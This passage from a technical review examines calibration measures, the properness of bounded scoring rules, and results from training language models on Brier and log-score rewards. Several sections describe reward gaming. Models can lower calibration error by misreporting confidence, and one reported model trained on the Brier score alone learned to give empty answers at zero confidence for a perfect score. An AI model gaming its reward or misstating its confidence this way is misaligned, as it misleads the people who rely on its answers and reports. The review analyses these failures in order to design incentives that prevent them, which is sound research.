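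Hartline and colleagues found a measure with all three properties for batches of questions whose outcomes are independent. There had been some reason to doubt that one measure could have all three, because moving reports toward the outcomes always improves a proper score but can make calibration worse. Suppose that the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. A constant report of 0.5 is calibrated, and so are reports that match every outcome. But the reports halfway between these, which alternate between 0.25 and 0.75, are badly miscalibrated.

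Their construction begins with a group of answers chosen in advance. Add up q − y over the group and square the total. The expected result is

(the total of q − p)² + the total of p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the reports, and the first is zero if the reports are honest. Reporting honestly is therefore the best strategy as long as the model cannot influence which answers are grouped together.

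With ordinary bins, a model can lower its expected calibration error by misreporting its confidence, because the reports determine the bins. The usual squared calibration error adds up the differences between outcomes and reported confidences in each bin, squares that total, and divides it by the number of answers in the bin and then by n, the number of answers overall. For an honest model that reports confidence p, each bin adds its average value of p(1 − p), divided by n, to the expected error. Ten equally noisy bins therefore add ten times as much as a single bin, so a model that uses ten can remove nine-tenths of its error from chance by giving every answer the same confidence.

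We can fix this by adding up the squared totals from all the bins and dividing once, by n², instead of dividing by the size of each bin. The variances of independent outcomes add up, so an honest model's expected error is the total of p(1 − p) over all the answers, divided by n², however the answers fall into bins. The model can still change the bins but gains nothing from it, and any bin in which the total of q − p is not zero adds to its expected error.

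This guarantee holds for any way of choosing bins that depends only on the reports. Hartline and colleagues draw a random boundary between 0 and 1, put the reports below it in one bin and the rest in the other, and compute the repaired error. Their averaged two-bin error is the average of this error over all possible boundaries. Small changes in the reports change it only slightly, whereas binned ECE can jump when a report crosses the edge of a bin. Varying the boundary also lets two bins detect any kind of miscalibration, given enough answers.

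Hartline and colleagues illustrate the measure with two questions whose success probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares honest reports with a constant report of 0.5 and also gives the ECE without bins.

| Right answers | Probability | ECE, honest | ECE, constant | Two-bin error, honest | Two-bin error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
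| Both | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Only the second | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Compared with honest reports, always reporting 0.5 halves the expected ECE but leaves the expected two-bin error unchanged, because 0.5 is the average of the two success probabilities. If the questions are drawn at random from a larger pool, that average varies from batch to batch, and honest reports are then strictly better than any others that depend only on the question.

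The advantage of honest, informative reports over a constant shrinks as the batch grows. For a calibrated model, Hartline and colleagues prove that the expected two-bin error is the expected Brier score divided by the number of answers, n. In the earlier example with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09/n for honest reports and 0.25/n for a constant 0.5. With 1,000 answers, the difference is 0.00016, whereas raising the constant from 0.5 to 0.55 would add 0.0025 to the error. The measure is truthful, but on large batches it gives a model very little incentive to be informative.

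### When the model also chooses the answer

The discussion above applies to fixed answers. A language model also chooses its answer, and that choice determines the success probability that its confidence has to match.

Imagine a model that always gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of 0. Its reports match the outcomes exactly, so its ECE and squared calibration error are both zero. Its Brier score is zero too. An honest model that is right 90% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and looks worse. This does not contradict properness, since 0 really is the true probability for the answer the model gave, and properness concerns only the report on a given answer. (Damani and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on the Brier score alone, because it learned to give empty answers with zero confidence.)

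Lu and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a model assigns a probability to each of several options and its confidence is the highest of them. Suppose there are ten options, and the best has a 50% chance of being right, another has 40% and a third has 10%. An honest model chooses the best option with a confidence of 0.5, and its expected repaired error is 0.25/n. A dishonest model could instead report 0.1 for every option. If the tie-breaking rule then selects the option with a 10% chance, the model's confidence is accurate and its expected error falls to 0.09/n, even though it is wrong nine times out of ten.

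Their correction adds a small charge for wrong answers:

corrected error = repaired squared error + (1 − accuracy)/n.

This works because each answer's expected error now falls as its success probability p rises. Before the division by n², the answer's outcome adds p(1 − p) to the expected error and the new penalty adds 1 − p, for a total of 1 − p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. In the example with ten options, the honest model now has an expected error of 0.75/n and the dishonest one 0.99/n.

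The correction is never more than 1/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. This keeps the measure complete and sound but makes the correction a weak deterrent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always states 0.95. On 1,000 answers, its expected corrected error is about 0.0027, nearly all of it from the overstatement. If it could state any confidence, it could lower this error to 0.001 by answering every question wrongly and stating 0. The theorem guarantees that perfectly honest reports with the best answers have the lowest expected error, but not that a good model with slightly wrong confidences beats a useless one. Lu and colleagues warn that their guarantees about rankings assume nearly calibrated models and may fail for language models after reinforcement learning.

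They tested the measures on image classifiers, after using temperature scaling to bring the classifiers close to calibration. For versions of one small network saved during 40 training runs, the rank correlation between ordinary binned ECE and classification error was 0.97 with 2,000 bins and −0.28 with five. Changing the number of bins could therefore reverse which versions looked better. The corrected measure's correlation stayed positive but dropped from 0.998 to 0.27. For a related truthful measure, which checks the probability of every class separately, the correlation dropped only from 0.99 to 0.88.

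### When outcomes arrive one at a time

These guarantees apply to models that make all their reports before learning any of the outcomes. A forecaster who reports every day sees how earlier forecasts turned out, and can use later reports to offset miscalibration caused by earlier bad luck.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence made of blocks of three events. The first event in each block is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the share of heads will usually differ a little from one half, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also begins each block with 0.5. If the coin lands heads, they report 0.5 again for the second event, knowing that it will not happen. If it lands tails, they report 0.5 for the third, knowing that it will. Exactly half of the events given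 0.5 then happen, so the ECE is zero. The strategic forecaster does worse on the Brier score, averaging 0.167 against 0.083 for the honest one.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound calibration measure is exactly truthful in this setting, even if the events are independent.

For example, suppose a measure ignores the order of events, and a forecaster predicts a number of fair coin tosses followed by an equal number of events that are certain to happen. On rare occasions, every coin will land tails. If the forecaster honestly gave each toss a 50% chance of heads and now honestly reports 1 for the certain events, the record will show that events given a 50% chance never happened. If the forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 instead, the record will show that they happened exactly half the time. With enough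 events, a measure that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones will give the second record a lower error. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected error by being honest except when every coin lands tails. The full proof extends this reasoning to measures that take account of order.

Qiao and Zhao (2025) had already found, in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, that a complete measure cannot be truthful if it also limits how much anyone can lose by acting on the forecasts. Small random variations in the true probabilities largely remove this conflict.

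The 2026 result may matter little in practice, because the cases in which lying must lower the penalty can be extremely rare. Haghtalab and colleagues had shown that computing the calibration error on random subsets of the events keeps an honest forecaster's penalty within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Gokul and colleagues bring that factor very close to 1 by taking an existing measure of calibration error, subtracting an allowance for chance and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

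### Diagnostic or training target

Calibration error is a suitable diagnostic when nobody has trained or adjusted the model to reduce it and each bin has enough answers to keep chance errors small. Even then, it needs to be paired with a measure on which a model can't score well by giving every answer the same confidence. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, uses the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE.

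Reporting ECE and AUROC together can show how two models differ. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models, on seven sets of questions. The larger model was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.116 against 0.163 for the smaller one, but its discrimination was hardly any better, with an AUROC of 0.810 against 0.806.

Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing a calibration measure that matches the proper score used with it. For the Brier score, the natural choice is the squared calibration error, because subtracting it from the score leaves the part that measures how informative the reports are.

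A model can minimise ECE by stating the same confidence every time, so ECE is a poor training target. The truthful measures remove that incentive, but they produce one number for a whole batch, which does not show which answers should have had a different confidence. They also rely on outcomes being independent, but forecasts about the same election or the same company will often be right or wrong together. The Brier score gives each answer its own score and already includes a penalty for miscalibration, so a developer can train on it and use the calibration error to check the result. It still gives a perfect score to a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence, so the training must also reward correct answers.

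## What does bounding a score change, and is the bounded rule still proper?

A bounded rule keeps its scores between two fixed limits. The Brier score stays between 0 and 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and developers who use it usually add one. The rule is still proper if a system gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. That depends on where in the calculation developers add the limit, and a one-line difference in the code can change the result.

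### Why limit a score?

Under the log score, one confident error can outweigh all of a model's other answers. Suppose a model gets 99 answers right with a stated confidence of 0.99 in each, and one wrong with 0.999999. The right answers together add about 1 to the total penalty, and the wrong one adds 13.8. If the model had stated a confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, its average penalty would be infinite. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) observe in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that written confidences often cluster near 0.95 or 1.00.

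The same imbalance can distort training. Suppose GRPO compares four responses to one question, with the negative log score as the reward. Three are right, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and one is wrong, with a confidence of 0.999999. The right answers then get advantages of 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53, so the extreme error leaves a gap of only 0.10 between stating 0.9 and stating 0.5.

Sometimes an apparent error is a mistake in the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of Polymarket, a prediction market that has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. The paper also cites an error rate of 1–5% for an automated system that looked up the outcomes.

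If the true outcome is 1 with probability p and the checker reverses it with probability e, the checker records a 1 with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. With e = 0.02 and p = 0.999, that is 0.979. Every proper rule makes 0.979 the best report, because the score depends on the recorded outcome and not the real one. Bounding the score can't correct this, but it reduces the penalty from the checker's mistakes. Compared with reporting 0.979, a model that keeps reporting 0.999 loses an average of 0.044 per answer under the unbounded log score and 0.0004 under the bounded Brier score.

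*Pitfalls* works out a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fraction e of the outcomes are recorded wrongly. A forecaster who raises every report below t to t, and lowers every report above 1 − t to 1 − t, gets the best expected log score at t = 2e/(1 + 2e). With 5% of the outcomes wrong, t is 0.091, and the expected score improves from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain is small because few of these questions have probabilities near 0 or 1, and it would be larger on a set where most do.

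A more mundane reason to bound a score is that nobody can pay or collect an infinite amount. A developer who adds a fixed reward for right answers also has to make sure the confidence penalty cannot outweigh it. With a reward of 1 and the log score as the penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right can expect at most 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

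### What does a limit cost?

A bounded score differs little between very high confidences. When an answer is wrong, stated confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 receive Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.9998, but log scores of 4.6 and 9.2. The higher confidence means a chance of error a hundred times smaller, a difference that may matter a great deal to someone relying on the stated confidence.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore suggests the log score for people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) gives a medical example in which a system sometimes reports a zero probability of a tumour for a patient who has one. Even if this happens rarely, the system should probably not be used. The log score would rule it out because its average score would be infinite. Under the Brier score, each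 such case adds at most 1 to the total, which would barely change the average over a few thousand easy patients.

The log score's advantage over the Brier score is much smaller than the difference in raw scores, though, because the log score is also much noisier. If p is 0.99 and a model states 0.9999, the average penalty for the overstatement is 0.036 per answer under the log score and 0.0001 under the Brier score, a ratio of nearly 370. But the honest report's lead takes about 640 answers to reach twice its standard error with the log score, and about 1,600 with the Brier score.

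The Brier score's weakness is greater when a test mixes rare events with even chances. *Pitfalls* describes a test with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets a better average of about 0.10. Their log scores are almost equal, at 0.347 and 0.338, if the second forecaster gets that 0.15 from calibrated reports of 0.18 and 0.82.

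### Rules with limits built in

A proper rule is bounded if H, the curve of honest expected scores, has a finite slope at both ends. The worst score for a right answer comes from a report of 0, and it equals the height at p = 1 of the tangent to H at p = 0. If the slope there is finite, so is that height. Similarly, the worst score for a wrong answer comes from a report of 1, and it equals the height at p = 0 of the tangent at p = 1. The Brier curve, p(1 − p), has slopes of 1 and −1 at its ends, so the Brier score is bounded. The log score's curve is vertical at both ends, so its worst scores are infinite.

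The Brier and spherical scores are therefore both bounded and strictly proper, as is every beta-family rule with α and β above zero. Raghu and colleagues use the beta-family rule with α = 2 and β = 4 to score agents that report their chance of eventual success at each step of a task. They recommend choosing α below β to emphasise failures where the agent was confident of success.

Their own formulas for the worst scores imply the opposite. With α = 2 and β = 4, a failure after a report of 1 scores 1/60, while a success after a report of 0 scores 1/30. The rule does put extra weight on overstatements at low confidence, such as reporting 0.3 when 0.1 would be right. A developer worried about failures after reports of 0.99 should choose α greater than β, as in the rule from the curve p − p³.

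A bounded rule can also penalize confident wrong answers more than the Brier score does. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) construct a family called Underconfidence-k, whose weight on users' thresholds rises as the threshold approaches 1 but stays finite. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence. A wrong answer at full confidence loses 1.26 when k = 1 and 1.69 when k = 4, compared with 1 under the Brier score on the same scale.

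*this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a model that chooses between options, is trained on a weighted sum of the log and Brier scores. Its description favours the Brier score because it "does not pay unboundedly for rare confident errors". The sum is strictly proper, but as long as the log score has any weight, the penalty for a confident error still has no limit, although it grows more slowly than under the log score alone.

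Developers can safely bound the reward at each threshold before they average over thresholds. When a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at t, but the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, without changing the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly bounds the reward at each threshold and then averages over all thresholds. The result is one of the strictly proper rules that come from adding up users' losses.

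### Linear rescaling

Rescaling a score by a positive multiplier leaves the best report unchanged, so developers can fit a bounded rule into any range. For example, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) scales a capped log reward to run from −1 to 1. Rescaling cannot bound an unlimited score, however, because any positive multiple of an unlimited score is also unlimited.

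The multiplier must also be the same for both outcomes. Standard GRPO can break this condition when a model forecasts events, because all the responses in a group concern the same event and share one outcome. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by therefore depends on that outcome.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the effect for large groups. Take reports clustered around 0.7 for an event whose probability is 0.7. If the event happens, small differences between reports change the Brier score at a rate of 2 × 0.3, and if it doesn't, at a rate of 2 × 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, which makes the "happened" cases count for more than they should. By the formula in *ALPHABET*, the training target becomes

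(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.84.

As the reports rise toward 0.84, the target rises further. Subtracting the group's average doesn't cause this problem, so Ye and colleagues keep that step and drop the division.

### Clipping the report

Clipping replaces a stated confidence outside a set range with the nearest end of that range before scoring. With a range from 0.001 to 0.999, a report of 1 counts as 0.999, and the worst log score is 6.9. Raghu and colleagues clip at one in a million, so their worst score is 13.8.

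Bounding doesn't change the incentive for a model whose success probability is inside the range. If a model's success probability is 0.9999, every report from 0.999 to 1 gets the same score, which is better in expectation than the score for any lower report. The honest report is among these, so the rule is still proper from 0 to 1, but it is strictly proper only inside the range. The score can't show whether a model that reported 0.9999 should have reported 0.9991.

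Part of a theorem by Tan and colleagues gives a convenient test of whether a rule is still proper after this or other modifications. As q increases, the score for a wrong answer rises and the score for a right answer falls. The rule is proper if the rate of rise divided by q equals the rate of fall divided by 1 − q at every q, and neither quotient is ever negative. For the log score, both quotients are 1/(q(1 − q)). Outside a clipped range, neither score changes, so both quotients are zero and the condition still holds.

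The exact clipping point can affect which confidence a model should report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues ask for a confidence from 0 to 10 and clip the corresponding probability to between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant that they add for numerical stability. Clipping changes only the probabilities for 0 and 10, but ε also determines when a model should move from 9 to 10. If ε is 0.001, 10 has a higher expected score than 9 once p exceeds 0.978. If ε is one in a million, p has to exceed 0.991.

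### A floor under the probability of what happened

Some programs leave the report unchanged and put a floor under the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The score is −ln of the larger of that probability and 0.001. The worst score is 6.9, as with clipping, but this rule is not proper.

Consider an event with a small probability p. A report of 0 costs nothing if the event does not happen and 6.9 if it does, so its expected score is p × ln(1/0.001). For p above the floor, an honest report has an expected score of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Reporting 0 is better when

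p ln(p/0.001) < −(1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For small p, the right-hand side is approximately p. Dividing by p leaves ln(p/0.001) < 1, so p must be less than 0.001 × e, or about 0.0027. For any probability below that, the best report is 0, and by symmetry, for any above 0.9973, it is 1. At p = 0.002, an honest report has an expected score of 0.0144, compared with 0.0138 for a report of 0.

Ye and colleagues prove that the rule is improper with a counterexample below the floor. If the event's probability is δ, less than 0.001, an honest report and a report of 0 both receive a penalty of 6.9 when the event happens. When it doesn't, the honest report receives a penalty of −ln(1 − δ) and the report of 0 receives none. The honest report's expected penalty is therefore higher by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). The incentive to misreport also extends above the floor, to probabilities up to 2.7 times as high. *ALPHABET*'s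 main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

Unlike the floor, clipping treats a report of 0 as 0.001, so it gives a penalty of 0.001 even when the event does not happen. This raises the expected score of a report of 0 at p = 0.002 from 0.0138 to 0.0148, so the honest report again has the lower score. The floor fails the test from Tan and colleagues because, for reports below 0.001, the score for one outcome stays fixed while the score for the other keeps changing.

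A floor of 0.001 does little damage unless many probabilities are extreme, but higher floors do more. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) describes a benchmark that replaces any token log-likelihood below −2 with −2, which is equivalent to a floor of 0.135 on the token's probability. On a yes-or-no question with that floor, a forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 0 whenever they believe the probability is below about 0.31. Tokens have many possible values, so this figure does not carry over directly, but it shows how fast the problem grows as the floor rises.

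### Squashing the finished score

A developer can also bound a score by passing it through a function that levels off, such as tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Suppose the developer rewards a model with tanh of the log of x, where x is the probability the model gave to the outcome. The reward simplifies to (x² − 1)/(x² + 1), which runs from −1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1.

With p = 0.7, an honest report scores −0.34 if the answer is right and −0.83 if it is wrong, averaging −0.49. A report of 1 scores 0 or −1, averaging −0.30, so the model does better by claiming certainty. The same is true for every p between 0.5 and 1. Bounding has turned a strictly proper score into one that, like absolute error, never favors a moderate report.

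This happens because tanh flattens large penalties more than small ones. A report of 0.7 has a log score of 0.36 if the answer is right and 1.20 if it is wrong. An honest report is best under the log score because, at q = p, a small increase in q gains as much on right answers as it loses on wrong ones, on average. A squashing function keeps that balance only if it is equally steep at both scores. Tanh is flatter at 1.20 than at 0.36, so it shrinks the loss more than the gain, and slightly overstating confidence improves the expected score.

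Milder functions do less harm. Taking tanh of the Brier score moves the best report at p = 0.7 to about 0.76. The mathematical-text benchmark also includes two ways to soften its log-likelihoods: the square root of the log loss, and the logarithm of one plus the log loss. Both grow slowly but have no upper bound. On a yes-or-no question with p = 0.7, the best reports under them would be about 0.94 and 0.86.

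Such scores can still be useful for comparing finished models. Under both of these scores and two different floors, GPT-5.5 with any amount of reasoning ranked above Opus 4.7, which ranked above GPT-5.4 nano. This consistent ranking is reassuring for models that nobody had trained on the score, but it doesn't justify using the same score as a reward.

Ignoring small penalties pushes reports toward 0.5, the opposite of the effect of flattening large ones. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) analyzes a loss that counts only the part of each score above a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 1/8 on the Brier score, a model with p = 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.65. A right answer at that confidence already incurs no penalty, so a higher report would only increase the penalty for a wrong answer. With an allowance of 1/4, the best report is 0.5.

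The same mathematics applies to risk-averse forecasters, and Bickel cites a remedy for them. If the function that converts scores into satisfaction is known and invertible, applying its inverse to the score first cancels its effect. For a developer who chose the squashing function, this remedy amounts to removing it.

### Squashing an internal number into a confidence

A squashing function does no such harm if it comes before the scoring rule. Many classifiers and probes compute an unlimited number z and turn it into a confidence with the sigmoid function:

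q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When z is 0, q is 0.5, and when z is 4.6, q is 0.99. Each confidence strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one z, and the score depends only on q. The best z is therefore the one that gives q = p, so the rule is still proper. A confidence of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite z.

Learning does change, because training adjusts z rather than q. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score with respect to z is its gradient with respect to q multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, q(1 − q). This slope is nearly zero when q is close to 0 or 1.

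For the log score, the gradient with respect to q is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)). The slope of the sigmoid cancels the denominator and leaves

q − y.

For the Brier score, the gradient with respect to q is 2(q − y), so nothing cancels and the result is

2(q − y)q(1 − q).

If a model states a confidence of 0.99 and is wrong, the gradient is 0.99 under the log score and 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, under the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9999, the gradients are 0.9999 and 0.0002. The Brier gradient for wrong answers is largest at a confidence of two thirds, where it is 0.30. The Brier score therefore corrects a wrong answer at two thirds about fifteen times as strongly as one at 0.99.

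These differences add up over training. Suppose an answer is always wrong, and a predictor starts with 0.99 confidence in it and takes small steps proportional to the gradient. With the same step size, falling to 0.5 takes about ten times as many steps under the Brier score as under the log score. From 0.9999, it takes about 490 times as many. Both rules have the same optimum, but a predictor that starts with extreme confidence might never reach it in a training run of ordinary length.

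*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) makes the argument in reverse. It requires a gradient proportional to the error q − y and derives the log score as the score that produces this gradient through a sigmoid. The result also weakens the worry that confident errors dominate training, because the gradient of the log score with respect to z never exceeds 1 in magnitude, even though the score is unbounded.

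This reassurance does not apply to a model that writes its confidence as text, because reinforcement learning does not then differentiate the score through a sigmoid. It samples a written number, computes the reward, and makes that number more or less likely. The size of the reward directly affects the update, so an unlimited penalty can do the damage described earlier. The Brier score's vanishing gradient does not cause the same problem here, because a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence still gets a much lower reward than one at 0.5.

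### A capped log rule for human forecasters

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes a bounded rule used in an app that trains people to judge their own confidence. Users answer a question, state how likely they are to be right, and immediately receive points. Greenberg wanted to keep the log score's incentives without its extreme penalties, which he feared would discourage beginners from ever stating high confidence or leave them with a score too low to recover from.

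The app accepts no confidence above 0.99. Let r be the chance of getting the question right by guessing, which is 0.5 for a true-or-false question. The points are

10 × (ln q − ln r)/(ln 0.99 − ln r) for a right answer

10 × (ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − r))/(ln 0.99 − ln r) for a wrong one.

These points are the log rewards multiplied by a common positive number, with a different constant added for each outcome, so the best report is unchanged. The constants make a report of r worth zero and make points positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Users in Greenberg's testing found other arrangements confusing. On a true-or-false question, the points are as follows.

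| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 4.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.6 | −23.6 |
| 0.99 | 10 | −57.3 |

A mistake at 0.99 therefore cancels the points from nearly six perfect answers, which is severe but recoverable. The rule is proper for beliefs between r and 0.99, and a user who is 99.9% sure can do no better than report 0.99. Greenberg accepts this limit because people struggle to grasp such small differences, and because learning to judge one-in-a-thousand chances would take an unrealistic number of questions. Those reasons apply less to software that can answer a hundred thousand questions overnight.

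For questions that ask for a numerical range, Greenberg went further and knowingly gave up properness. The known proper rules had unlimited penalties and sometimes took points away when the true value fell inside the user's range. He designed replacements that behave as users expect, and raised any score below −57.3 to −57.3. He supports all these choices with user testing and some admitted speculation about how people learn, but offers no measured comparison of how well users learned under different rules.

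The table sets out the properness and side effects of each way of limiting a score or a report.

| Device | Still proper? | On what range | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule bounded by nature (Brier, spherical) | Yes, strictly | 0 to 1 | Hardly separates 0.99 from 0.9999 |
| Linear rescaling with one positive multiplier | Yes, if the original rule was | Same as the original rule | Cannot bound an unlimited score |
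| Clipping reports to 0.001–0.999 | Yes, but strictly only inside the range | 0 to 1 | Gives all reports beyond the same end equal scores |
| Floor of 0.001 under the probability of what happened | No | Honesty is best only from about 0.0027 to 0.9973, and at exactly 0 or 1 | Rewards reports of 0 or 1 for probabilities outside that range |
| Squashing the finished log score with tanh | No | Honesty is best only at exactly 0 or 1 | Rewards claims of certainty |
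| Sigmoid from an internal number to a confidence | Yes, strictly if the scoring rule is | Between 0 and 1, without the ends | Under Brier, almost stops learning from very confident errors |
| Greenberg's capped log rule | Yes | From the chance of a lucky guess to 0.99 | Users cannot express near-certainty |

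## What happened when language models were trained on proper scores?

Several research groups have used the Brier score or the log score to train language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. After training, the models' stated confidences were nearly always closer to the observed frequencies. The gain varied greatly by model, and some of the most striking figures come from comparisons with very weak baselines.

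### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence. The reward is

y − (q − y)²,

a correctness reward minus the Brier score. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. They prove that the best response is the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability.

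Their main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used 20,000 training questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained with GRPO, sampling 32 responses to each question, but left out its usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The baseline was the same model trained on the correctness reward alone.

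They then tested the models on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar datasets ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
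| Same, with token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Same, with a probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Same, with a classifier trained on the log score | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Same, with a classifier trained on the Brier score | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

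RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which is well within the noise for 1,000 questions.

The 0.37 is easy to beat, though. The correctness-only model is wrong on 37% of the questions, so always stating 100% confidence would give it exactly the same ECE and Brier score. Its AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. Nobody had trained it to state a confidence, either. The evaluators added an unfinished sentence about confidence to its response, and the model filled in the number.

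If RLCR reported a constant confidence of 0.62, its ECE would be close to zero and its Brier score would be about 0.235. Its Brier score is 0.21, so its confidences contain some information about individual answers, but the improvement over a constant is much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests. The probe, with a Brier score of 0.24, does no better than a constant.

The classifiers are a harder comparison for RLCR because each is a second 7-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, they come close to RLCR on every measure. RLCR leads more clearly on the unfamiliar datasets, and it needs only one model.

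Even there, an ECE of 0.21 means that stated confidences differ from the observed frequencies by 21 percentage points on average. The average also hides large differences between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method is right about 90% of the time, the correctness-only model looks well calibrated because it states 85–100% confidence on every question.

RLCR changes both the reward and the format of the response. Damani and colleagues tested the two separately, and most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When they told the trained RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

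They also repeated the HotpotQA training on two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 for the correctness reward and 0.09 for RLCR, and on the unfamiliar datasets it was 0.48 and 0.20. With Qwen3-8B, the improvement on HotpotQA was much smaller, with ECE falling from 0.36 to 0.23, and on the unfamiliar datasets ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The higher accuracy on unfamiliar datasets in the first experiment did not recur. RLCR scored 1.5 points below correctness-only training with OLMo-2 and 0.1 points above it with Qwen3, so it probably has little effect on accuracy.

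### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can mark almost without error. RLCR got 72.7% of the test problems right with an ECE of 0.10, and the correctness-only model got 72.9% right with an ECE of 0.26. The classifiers did better here than on HotpotQA, matching RLCR's ECE and reaching an AUROC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67.

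The written analyses were part of the problem because on mathematics they tended to be generic remarks with little connection to the steps of the solution. To improve them, Damani and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write analyses of 500 of the original model's solutions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the result before starting RLCR. This supervised warm-up raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08, the best result on mathematics.

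But accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for correctness-only training. Most of this loss came from a formatting habit rather than forgetting. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an apparently random number in the answer field. When they added a short warning to the prompt against putting arbitrary numbers there for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

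The warning also weakened the calibration result. On the other subjects, the warmed-up model had an ECE of 0.18 without the warning and 0.21 with it, compared with 0.25 for plain RLCR.

### Training only the confidence

A developer can also train only the reported confidence, not the answers. If a reward for calibration also trains the answers, the model may change them to exploit it. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score alone to whole responses, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect score at 0% accuracy. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

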